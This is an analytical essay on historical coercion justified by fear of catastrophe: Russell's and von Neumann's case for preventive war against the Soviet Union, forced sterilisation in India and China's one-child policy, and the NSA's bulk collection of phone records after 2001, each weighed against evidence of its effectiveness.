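Russell's most notorious remarks came on 20 November 1948, at Westminster School in London. In his talk he advised strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians saw they couldn't win a war. When someone then asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, he replied that if Russia's aggressive policy continued, there were three alternatives: war before Russia had the bomb, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the two wars seemed clear to him.

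Newspapers reported that Russell had called for an atomic war, and one quoted him as saying that Britain must either fight Russia before it had the bomb or lie down and be governed. Blitz found no such sentence in the typescript or the published version, but Time was still printing a form of it when Russell was 89. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, heard the talk as a schoolboy and remembered Russell advocating a nuclear first strike. When a scholar pointed out that Russell had said "if", Lawson answered that Russell had expected the condition to be met. Lawson had a point, since anyone who shared that expectation would have heard a case for fighting soon. But Russell's recommendation that evening was to build up the alliance.

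Russell wrote to *The Observer* the following week that he had not urged immediate war, which was true, but the accusation persisted. Bone records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted by 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on "the desirability of a preventive war". In his Nobel lecture the next month, Russell suggested that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks.

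Russell's later accounts conflict. In 1951 he admitted he had hoped that threats would make the Russians accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954, and in 1959 Russell told the BBC it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, though he said he meant the threat of war. He said he had completely forgotten the policy, and in his autobiography he mentioned only one letter and one speech.

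Perkins counts more than a dozen public statements Russell made about Russia and war between 1945 and 1948, and doubts Russell could have forgotten them all. He suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, wanted to draw attention away from how harsh the Marseille letter was. Blitz thinks Russell was worn down by critics and muddled his own record. Perkins's explanation fits better with the 1951 admission, which shows that Russell still remembered the policy three years before Marseille reminded him.

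### Von Neumann and the case for attack

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, wanted to attack the Soviet Union whether or not it accepted any terms. His best-known remark on the subject is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Like Russell, he thought the world needed a single government, and he believed this was impossible while Soviet communism dominated half the globe.

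The source for this remark is *Passing of a Great Mind*, an article Blair (1957) wrote for Life in the month von Neumann died. Blair dates the remark to 1950 but doesn't say who heard it or where. Later books take it from him, and American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* wrongly dates its publication in Life to 1950. The exact words are therefore uncertain. The general position is more credible, because Blair described it in a national magazine while many of von Neumann's colleagues were alive to correct him. If the date is right, von Neumann was still arguing for an attack after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

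Some officers agreed with him. Major General Orville Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter in 1950 that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week" (History News Network, *Quote of the Day*, 2006). The Air Force suspended him. NSC-68, the American government's main planning document, had already rejected a surprise attack as "morally corrosive" in April 1950. It also warned that a satisfactory international order would be hard to create after such a war. If so, even winning the war might not have produced the world government that was supposed to justify it.

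### The Soviet bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, which ended any hope of a one-sided atomic war. The two countries went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

Governments eventually settled for much less than Baruch had proposed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Five countries may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Governments still own their nuclear plants, members can leave the treaty with three months' notice, and the great powers can still protect themselves with their vetoes in the Security Council.

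The treaty has worked better than Baruch would have expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine had them in 2025. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty. The treaty has also had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty also did little about Russell's main fear, a war between America and the Soviet Union. To prevent one, they relied mostly on the fear of retaliation, and later also on agreements to limit their weapons.

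### Wrong forecast or good luck

The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against the most confident predictions of one, though it doesn't settle whether Russell's forecast was wrong. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% a year since 1949, the world would have had only about a 2% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%, so the evidence favors the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of nearly 50.

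However, the record does little to distinguish between smaller risks. At 1% a year, the world would have had a 46% chance of avoiding a nuclear war over the whole period, half the chance at 0.1%. The corresponding 54% chance of war is close to Russell's odds of six to four, though he probably had a nearer war in mind.

Several near-misses suggest that the risk was not tiny. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an officer on board, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo before Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him down. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a training exercise as a huge Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the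 officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the report.

None of these incidents was certain to lead to war. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and the Americans checked their other sensors in 1979 and found no missiles. Safeguards helped prevent war, as did luck, but nobody in 1948 could have counted on a man like Arkhipov being aboard that submarine. The Dish's *Bertrand Russell, Peacenik?* (2014) gives similar weight to chance and attributes the end of the Cold War danger partly to Mikhail Gorbachev's miscalculations.

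Even if the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war, Russell's ultimatum wasn't necessarily a better choice. The near-misses raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe, but they don't show that Stalin would have given in, that the war would have been short or that a world government would have lasted. Someone who thinks the world had a 50% chance of a nuclear war after 1949 could still reject an ultimatum that had a 90% chance of starting a smaller one in 1948.

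### The option between world government and ruin

Baruch opened his speech by offering a choice between "World Peace or World Destruction", and Russell often wrote in similar terms. But Russell's *Cavalcade* article that proposed the ultimatum also described a more limited option. America could keep its bombs for the time being and promise to protect any country that joined its alliance and agreed not to make its own. Perkins notes that this anticipated NATO by four years. In April 1948 Russell listed six possible futures for the world and ranked a stable division into two zones as the best.

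Others were developing similar ideas. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) circulated *Atomic Power and World Order*, a draft of the book in which Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars. He reasoned that a country that expects retaliation has good reason not to attack. America roughly followed this policy, together with Kennan's containment.

Russell had considered the limited option. He thought the division into two zones was unlikely, because he considered the Russians insincere when they talked of coexistence, and he thought an alliance couldn't guarantee permanent peace. He was right that it couldn't, but an advocate who accepts only permanent safety will reject every limited measure, however much it reduces the danger. The fair comparison was between the danger that remained under an alliance and the danger of a war in 1948 followed by a world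 government that nobody could leave.

Someone following the rule in 1946 would have supported the alliance and further talks on inspection, and might have supported the Baruch Plan if its members had agreed who would enforce it and how a country could leave. They would have opposed the ultimatum, because it depended on Stalin giving in or losing quickly, and there was little evidence for either. Russell's best reply would have been that no threat could work at so little risk once the Soviet Union had the bomb, so waiting for better evidence meant giving up the option. He was right that the chance would soon disappear, and it was gone by the autumn of 1949. But Stalin died in 1953, and the new Soviet leaders were easier to negotiate with than Russell had expected when he wrote to Marseille.

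## Forced population control in India and China

In 1954 a fund set up by Hugh Moore, an American maker of paper cups, published a pamphlet with the words "The Population Bomb" on its cover, and it eventually distributed over two million copies. The phrase likened human reproduction to the weapon Russell feared. No government issued Russell's ultimatum, but the governments of India and China did act on the fear of overpopulation. Their doctors sterilised tens of millions of people, many against their will.

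### Ehrlich's famines and Hardin's pasture

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich borrowed the pamphlet's title for his paperback *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968). It sold millions of copies, and according to The Conversation's *A long fuse* he appeared more than 20 times on America's best-known late-night talk show. The book opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

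Ehrlich's argument rested on doubling times. The world's population was doubling about every 37 years, and the populations of many poor countries every 20 to 35. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, roads, electricity and doctors in that time just to keep its people from getting poorer. Ehrlich didn't believe farmers in poor countries could keep up.

Ehrlich wanted the United States to control its own population with incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He favoured triage for food aid, an idea he took from William and Paul Paddock's book *Famine—1975!*. Army medics with too many casualties leave those who will die anyway and treat those whom prompt care can save. The Paddocks proposed sorting countries in the same way, and thought India was probably beyond saving and, if so, should get no more food. An Indian minister had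 suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought America should have pressed India to do it and offered helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

In his last chapter, Ehrlich considered that he might be wrong and offered a version of Pascal's wager. His programme would save the world if he was right, and would still leave people better fed, better housed and happier if he was wrong. The wager leaves out the men the doctors would have operated on and the Indians who would have gone without American grain. It sets both the certain harm and the risk of tyranny in the break-even formula to zero, so any danger at all would justify the measure.

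A careful reader in 1968 could also have noticed that Ehrlich expected the famines within a few years but wrote that even drastic population control would need decades to work. Sterilising Indian fathers could therefore have prevented almost none of the starvation that made his case urgent. It could only have helped with later famines, and there was time to try milder measures against those.

In the same year, the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave a more general argument for coercion in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). He imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought parents were in the same position wherever society paid part of the cost of raising their children. He thought asking people to hold back wouldn't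 work, because those who ignored the request would have more children than those who listened.

His answer was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", a rule that a majority of the people affected impose on everyone, themselves included. He compared it to the law against robbing banks, which doesn't rely on robbers' sense of responsibility and which people accept because it protects them too. Taxes work the same way. In form, such a rule belongs on the lowest step of the scale, with driving licences, although limiting how many children people have is far more intrusive than requiring a driving test. Hardin didn't work out what the limit should be or who would enforce it. But majority agreement is a demanding condition, and a government that has suspended elections can't meet it.

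### Foreign money and Indian targets

India started the world's first state programme to limit population in 1951, well before Ehrlich wrote. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) describes how foreign experts shaped it. Princeton demographers had argued that high fertility kept poor countries poor, and a study of India commissioned by the World Bank in the 1950s made the same case and strongly influenced Indian officials. From the mid-1960s the central government gave each state a target and paid people who agreed to be sterilised or to have an intrauterine device fitted.

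Foreign governments and institutions also paid for some of the sterilisation programmes. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) puts the World Bank's support at $66 million between 1972 and 1980. According to The New York Sun's *Birth Control*, the Bank pressed India to increase sterilisations sharply, and its president, Robert McNamara, reviewed the programme and more or less applauded it. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package*, which draws on the historian Gyan Prakash, argues that coercion itself began before 1975.

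Still, Indian policymakers had mostly insisted on persuasion and payment. They had discussed compulsory sterilisation but backed away from it, as might be expected of an elected government.

### Sterilisation under the Emergency

On 25 June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency. A court had just found her guilty of electoral malpractice, and she risked losing office. Her government arrested 676 politicians that night, according to Pelras and Renk. They also cite Amnesty International's estimate that it jailed 140,000 people without trial during the Emergency. The government censored the press, and parliament postponed the election due in early 1976. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled by four to one that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment in court while the Emergency lasted. Judges in the majority cited *Liversidge v Anderson*, the British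 wartime ruling that Lord Atkin had opposed.

These powers belong on the third step of the scale. At first they had nothing to do with population. The sterilisation drive began only in April 1976, when the government issued a National Population Policy and said states could make sterilisation compulsory by law if they thought it necessary. Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government post, toured the country pressing officials to do more. Williams, in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, argues that the government saw family planning as a technical fix for poverty, which Gandhi had promised to abolish. People who supported the Emergency in 1975 because they were tired of strikes and shortages had no say when Sanjay used it to push sterilisation.

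Officials could usually coerce people without a law that mentioned compulsion. Singh and Vincent describe how state governments could withhold pay and promotion from their employees, including schoolteachers, until they were sterilised or brought in enough other people to meet a quota. Families needed a sterilisation certificate to get housing, irrigation water, ration cards or treatment at public clinics. District officers who met their targets won gold medals. In some places the police rounded men up. In November 1976 they surrounded the village of Uttawar, in Haryana, before dawn and took many of its men away for vasectomies.

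The official figures come from the Shah Commission, an inquiry that the next government set up in 1977. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a reply to a question in parliament, reproduces them.

| State or territory | Sterilisations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 |
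| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

The total for 1976–77 was 91% above the target. Health ministry yearbooks give a slightly higher total, 8.3 million, about three-quarters of them vasectomies. Surgeons performed 1.7 million operations in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to The Luminary, a Lancaster University magazine.

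The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, about one for every 6,000 operations over the two years. The true number may be higher, since a death was counted only if the family came forward. The commission also received 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. The ministry was replying to an MP who had asked how many of the operations were forced and whether the victims received compensation, but it answered neither question.

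Gandhi called an election in January 1977, apparently expecting to win, and the sterilisation drive stopped almost at once. In March her Congress party lost power for the first time since independence. She lost her own seat, and Sanjay lost his first race for parliament. In Uttar Pradesh, where the number of sterilisations had risen more than sixfold in a year, Congress won none of the 85 seats. Voters had plenty of other reasons to be angry, but Pelras and Renk found that the states with the most coercion were more likely to turn against Congress. The election was the first time anyone had asked the people affected whether they agreed to the coercion, as Hardin's argument required.

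The election also shows that a third-step power can end peacefully. But this one ended because Gandhi misjudged the voters, and she could legally have postponed the election again.

### Vaccination and trust after the drive

The people who pressed villagers to be sterilised were often the same health workers who later asked them to vaccinate their children. Pelras and Renk tested whether parents had stopped following the health workers' advice. They measured coercion by the share of a state's sterilisations in 1976–77 beyond the number the central government had considered achievable. They compared children born after the drive with their older siblings, so permanent features of a family, such as its religion or its distance from a clinic, could not explain the difference.

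Children born afterwards in states where half of the sterilisations were excessive were 17% less likely to receive any vaccine than children in states where none were, and 34% less likely to receive the one against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. By the same study's estimate, this left about six million more children without the triple vaccine. The published version, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023), used figures for districts instead of states and again found a substantial fall in vaccination. During a polio outbreak in 2002, some parents in northern India refused the oral vaccine because they had heard it would secretly sterilise their children.

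Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, looked for effects of the sterilisation drive forty years later. Most Indian households pay private practitioners, many without medical qualifications, even where a qualified public doctor would treat them for free. Sur used the distance from New Delhi to each state capital as a stand-in for Sanjay Gandhi's influence, because that distance had little relation to sterilisation numbers before 1976 and then suddenly explained much of the variation. He estimates that average exposure to the drive lowers the use of public health care today by 18.6 percentage points, in a sample where 44.2% of households use it. People in the most affected states also have less confidence in government doctors.

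This estimate is less reliable than the comparison between siblings. It assumes distance from Delhi affects people's choice of doctor only through the sterilisation drive, but northern and southern India differ in many other ways. Sur checked several of these, including earlier population growth, income and voting, and found no pattern that would explain the result. Still, 18.6 points is a surprisingly large effect for a campaign that lasted less than a year.

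Singh and Vincent compared districts above and below the median level of coercion, before and after the drive, and found that murders rose by about 17% and reported rapes by about 33% in the high-coercion districts. They can't tell how much of the increase in reported rapes was due to more women reporting rape. They also found no evidence that the drive reduced fertility. Many of the eight million operations may have been vasectomies on men who had already had their last child, since officials with quotas to fill had reason to pick the men who would object least.

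The drive damaged the programme it was meant to speed up. The economist Ravi Gulhati judged in *India's Population Policy* that family planning "suffered a major setback during the Emergency". Vasectomies fell from 74% of sterilisations in 1970 to 1.2% in 2015, according to *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India*. By 2015 nearly all the patients were women, for whom the operation is more invasive.

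### Song Jian's projections

China had no contested elections or independent courts to suspend, so its government didn't need an emergency to acquire extreme power. It used this power to limit births on the advice of Song Jian, a missile scientist. Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who interviewed many of the people involved, describes how this happened in *Just One Child* (2008). Song was an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket towards a target. While visiting Europe in the 1970s, he found work that applied the same mathematics to population, inspired by the Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth*. Back in China, he could use the missile ministry's computers when most of the country's social scientists had nothing better than a calculator.

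Song's team projected China's population, then a little under a billion, a hundred years ahead. They published the results in early 1980.

| Children per woman, held constant | Projected population in 2080 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (their figure for 1975) | 4.26 billion |
| 2.3 (their figure for 1978) | 2.12 billion |
| 2.0 | 1.47 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.78 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.37 billion |

They also calculated that China's land and water could best support 650 to 700 million people. To reach that population within a century, most couples would have to stop at one child for several decades.

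The arithmetic was sound, but the projections assumed that fertility would stay the same for a hundred years unless the state changed it. The team's own figures were evidence against this, since they showed fertility falling by almost a quarter in three years. Later surveys put the 1978 figure closer to 2.7, but they show an even steeper fall over the decade, from about 5.8 in 1970. The model also assumed that the state could set the birth rate directly. Song's training in rocketry had not prepared him for families who hid from inspectors or preferred sons. The estimate of how many people China could support depended on guesses about future farm yields and diets, much as Ehrlich's forecast had.

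Some people raised these problems at the time. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a Communist Party school in Shanxi, argued at a conference in 1979 that peasants who depended on sons in old age would never accept a one-child limit. He proposed letting couples have two children, as long as they married late and waited several years between births.

China's leadership chose a one-child limit. In an open letter of 25 September 1980, the party's Central Committee asked its members to set an example, and said that in thirty years population pressure would have eased and a different policy would be possible. Nobody outside the party could hold it to that date, so its promise was much weaker than the sunset clause in Britain's 1939 Act.

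Enforcement peaked in 1983, when doctors performed about 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. Local officials fined couples for extra births, dismissed them from state jobs and sometimes wrecked their houses. Peasants resisted so strongly that the government began allowing exceptions in 1984, and most provinces eventually let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. The fines became a source of income for local governments, and 24 provinces collected about 20 billion yuan in 2012. The government allowed all couples two children from January 2016, five years later than the letter had suggested, and three from 2021.

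By the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born in China for every 100 girls, because many parents who were allowed only one or two children aborted girls. South Korea had a similar though smaller imbalance around 1990 without any limit on births, so China's birth limits probably led many more parents to act on an existing preference for sons rather than creating that preference.

### The dispute over 400 million births

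Chinese officials have long said that birth control prevented 400 million births. That figure counts from 1970, a decade before the one-child policy, and is based on extending the high birth rates of the 1950s and 1960s into later decades. If fertility was 5.8 births per woman in 1970, about 2.7 in 1978 and roughly 1.6 when the policy ended, around three-quarters of the fall came before the policy started. Fertility hardly fell in the 1980s, the policy's strictest decade.

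The sociologist Martin Whyte and the demographers Wang Feng and Yong Cai therefore called the 400 million a myth in 2015. Wang, Cai and Gu had earlier pointed out that births also fell steeply in 16 countries whose birth rates in 1970 were similar to China's.

Daniel Goodkind, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, used the same 16 countries in 2017 to argue the opposite. He calculated that China would have had 360 to 520 million more people in 2015 if it had not restricted births since the early 1970s. The lower figure comes from a comparison with Vietnam and the higher one from a comparison with the 16 countries, which also implies that the one-child policy accounts for most of the difference. His totals are so large partly because they include the children and grandchildren whom the unborn would have had. He also thinks that fertility would have risen in the 1980s without the restrictions,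 because the end of collective farming gave peasants more reason to want sons. If so, the restrictions could have had a strong effect even though fertility stayed flat in that decade.

In a 2019 study, Stuart Gietel-Basten and colleagues tried to choose the comparison less arbitrarily by building a "synthetic China" from a weighted mix of other countries that had matched the real one before the 1970s. The milder policy of the 1970s, which officials called "later, longer, fewer", appeared to have lowered fertility substantially. The one-child policy lowered it so little further that the difference was not statistically significant. This seems to be the best available estimate, though no mix of small countries can reliably show how fertility would have changed in a country as unusual as Mao's China.

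The 1970s campaign wasn't voluntary either. Whyte and his colleagues stress that officials set birth quotas and pressed women into abortions and sterilisations years before 1980. China's record therefore shows that its harshest policy added little to a fairly harsh one. Other places provide better evidence about gentle measures. Thailand promoted contraception with free clinics and humour, and its fertility fell from about 5.6 in 1970 to 2.1 in 1990, slightly lower than China's. The economist Amartya Sen similarly compared China with Kerala, which has unusually good schools and health care for women. Kerala's fertility fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0. Kerala was also the only large Indian state that missed its sterilisation target in 1976–77.

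### Three separate errors

Advocates of coercion overstated the danger. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, many of them in countries at war or badly governed, and the world's death rate fell. In a later edition of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich extended his forecast to "the 1970s and 1980s", but it was still wrong. India, which the Paddocks would have left to starve, had a record harvest in 1975–76, just before the sterilisation drive began.

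They also overstated how much further coercion could lower fertility. This would have mattered even if Ehrlich had been right about the famines, because a drive that doesn't lower fertility can't prevent them. As with the virologist's police state, doubt about whether the measure would work should have counted as much as doubt about the danger.

Supporters of forced population control also underrated gentler measures. Fertility in China was already falling fast. Before India turned to quotas and the police, it had never properly tried the combination of schooling, health care and contraception that worked in Kerala.

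Defenders of the alarm have a good answer to the charge that they overstated the danger, which is that population growth was a real problem. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and has more than eight billion now, and India depended on American grain after its monsoon failed in both 1965 and 1966. India escaped the danger because plant breeders such as Norman Borlaug had spent twenty years developing short, high-yielding wheat, and because Indian officials took the risk of importing thousands of tonnes of the seed. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Nobody could have promised that increase in advance. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new crops had only bought humanity "a breathing space", and he urged governments to slow population growth. Forty years after *The Population Bomb* was published, Ehrlich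 and his wife Anne wrote that the book was still useful "despite its flaws", emphasising the finite capacity of the Earth.

This answer is a better excuse for the fear than for the certainty. The new wheat was already growing in India when Ehrlich declared the battle over, and an American aid official had named the "green revolution" two months before the book came out. The answer also doesn't excuse the coercion. If higher yields depended on effort that nobody could count on, that was a reason to spend more on crop research, which required no coercion and could help within a few seasons.

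Someone following the rule would have supported that research in 1968, along with free contraception and schools for girls. They would have opposed the Indian drive in 1976 whether or not Ehrlich was right, because nobody had shown that forced vasectomies would reduce births in time to matter. China in 1980 is a harder case, since a billion people lived there and many remembered the famine of 1959–61. But the party also had a milder proposal, Liang's two-child plan, which it allowed him to try from 1985 in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi. Between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, Yicheng's population grew by about 21%, compared with about 25% for the whole country.

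A two-child limit could also have been tightened later if it had failed, whereas the effects of the one-child policy have proved very hard to reverse. Annual births in China fell by about half between 2016 and 2023, after the government had relaxed the limit. The United Nations now projects a population of roughly 630 million in 2100, slightly below the range Song's team considered ideal. Since 2025 the Chinese government has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each small child, hoping to prevent this decline.

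## Mass surveillance in the United States after 11 September 2001

In November 2001 the American vice president, Dick Cheney, reportedly proposed a rule that left out how probable a danger was, whereas Ehrlich's wager had left out the harm that forced sterilisation would do. Al-Qaeda had killed almost 3,000 people two months earlier, and the CIA had learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. That autumn the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began secretly collecting the phone records of most Americans.

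### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind reported in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* that Cheney told a meeting that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". In *Summer Reading*, Petzold (2006) quotes Cheney's next words, "It's not about our analysis", and grants that the doctrine sounds reasonable on the surface.

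A nuclear bomb in a large city might kill 500,000 people, so a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of 5,000 lives. That is more than died on 11 September, and it justifies a great deal of effort. But the doctrine treats the attack as certain, which raises the expected loss to 500,000. Suppose a war would remove the danger completely but kill 50,000 people. Under the doctrine, the war would seem to save ten times as many people as it killed. With a 1% chance of an attack, it would kill ten times as many people as it saved in expectation, and it would break even only if the chance were 10%.

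The doctrine changes the decision only when the response would do serious harm, which is when a government most needs to know whether the chance is 1% or 30%. Questioning the scientists did little harm, so it was worth doing at a 1% chance and would have been at a far lower one.

A government that follows the doctrine also can't rank its suspicions by likelihood. If it has 100 suspicions, each with a 1% chance of being right, it should expect about one to be true, but it has to act as if all of them were. The Soufan Center, a security institute, complains that this kind of thinking takes time and resources away from working out how likely the various threats are. The doctrine also leads to contradictory conclusions when applied to the government's response, because if there is a 1% chance that a surveillance agency will one day serve a dictator, that must also be treated as a certainty.

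Cheney may have meant only that nobody should wait for courtroom proof before acting against a nuclear threat. If so, he was right, but weighing expected losses already leads to that conclusion. According to Suskind, whose account Carnegie Endowment (2006) summarises, Cheney also applied this reasoning beyond the Pakistani case, to the possibility of Saddam Hussein developing a nuclear weapon. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no active nuclear programme.

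### Bulk collection under Section 215

The phone records programme began as one of several emergency measures that President George W. Bush authorised without a court order. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) is the fullest public account of it. The board is an independent agency whose five members come from both parties and can read classified files.

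Phone companies gave the NSA a daily list of nearly all their customers' calls, with the two numbers, the time and the duration, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then see every number that had been in contact with it, all of those numbers' contacts, and all of *their* contacts. If each phone had contacted 100 new numbers, one search would reach more than a million numbers.

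Such lists can reveal a lot without recordings of the calls. The board gives the example of someone who calls an HIV testing service, then a doctor, then a health insurer, all within an hour.

In May 2006 the government changed the programme's legal basis to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation. The government persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally heard only the government's lawyers, that everybody's phone records were relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them. The board's majority rejected this reading as circular and unlimited. It also pointed out that the section authorised the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

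Hardly anyone reading the statute could have guessed that it covered their own phone records. The court did not write or publish a legal explanation until August 2013. By then it had been approving the programme for seven years, and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had revealed the programme to the press.

The court renewed its order for the programme about every 90 days, and the intelligence committees in Congress received briefings. But the court relied on the NSA's own account of its activities. In 2009 the court learned that the agency had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the suspicion test. The oversight board found no deliberate abuse in this or other violations, and attributed them to the system's complexity and size. The board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, and its first full-time chairman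 took office a week before Snowden's leak.

Section 215 also had a sunset clause, and Congress twice extended it while the programme was running. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly".

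In practice the programme was closer to the third step than the second, because it covered almost the whole population and voters couldn't object to it when they didn't know it existed. It looked like a second-step power because it had court oversight and an end date.

### The fifty-four success stories

In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the leaked programmes had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. That October he agreed under questioning that not all of them were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States.

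The government's list had 54 entries. Most involved a different programme, Section 702, which targets foreigners abroad, and only 12 involved the phone records. The board read the classified files on all 12 and sorted the cases by what the records had contributed, placing some in more than one category.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
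| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped investigators sort urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Showed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway to defend the collection of phone records. The NSA discovered the plot by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, in which someone in America urgently asked for advice about mixing explosives. The FBI traced the sender, Najibullah Zazi, to Colorado and followed him to New York, where he learned that he was under surveillance and abandoned the plot. The phone records contributed one previously unknown number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

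The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who, with three other men, sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. None of them was planning an attack. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number had already come up in other inquiries, so the board thought agents might have found him anyway. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal. It added that the classified record didn't support any impression given by officials' public statements that the phone records were important to the case.

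Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the September 11 attacks. Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where they came from. The board replied that the agency already had the safe house's number and could have asked American phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but didn't tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist.

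A separate panel appointed by President Obama reached much the same conclusion in December 2013. It found that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the programme.

### New America's count of terrorism cases

Both panels started with the programme and asked what it had achieved, whereas a January 2014 study by the think tank New America started with terrorism cases. Its researchers listed 225 people linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups whom the United States had charged with terrorism since 2001. They then used court records and news reports to find out what had started each investigation.

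Most of the cases began with informants, tips from families and communities, or other traditional methods. At most 1.8% began with the phone records, which is four people, the number convicted in the Moalin case. Section 702 surveillance began 4.4%.

New America's researchers couldn't see classified files, and for more than a quarter of the defendants they found no public explanation of how the investigation began. Some of those cases may have begun with the NSA, since an agency has reason to keep a secret source out of court papers. The count also leaves out plots abroad and help that arrived after an investigation had started. But the board did have access to the classified files, and it found no additional successes for the phone records.

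### Benefits that leave no case file

Two of the board's five members opposed ending the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme can't be judged only by whether it has already stopped an unknown attack. Officials similarly compared the programme to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which can be worth having even in a year without burglaries or fires.

The NSA's phone records programme had real plots to detect, but it gave no warning of the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. If a useful programme had a 50% chance of detecting each plot, it would miss all three one time in eight. A useless programme would always miss them, so the three misses favour the view that the programme was useless by a likelihood ratio of 8. The airliner bomber flew in from Amsterdam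 and may never have phoned anyone in America. Leaving him out reduces the ratio to 4, which is still significant evidence but wouldn't persuade someone who began with great confidence in the programme.

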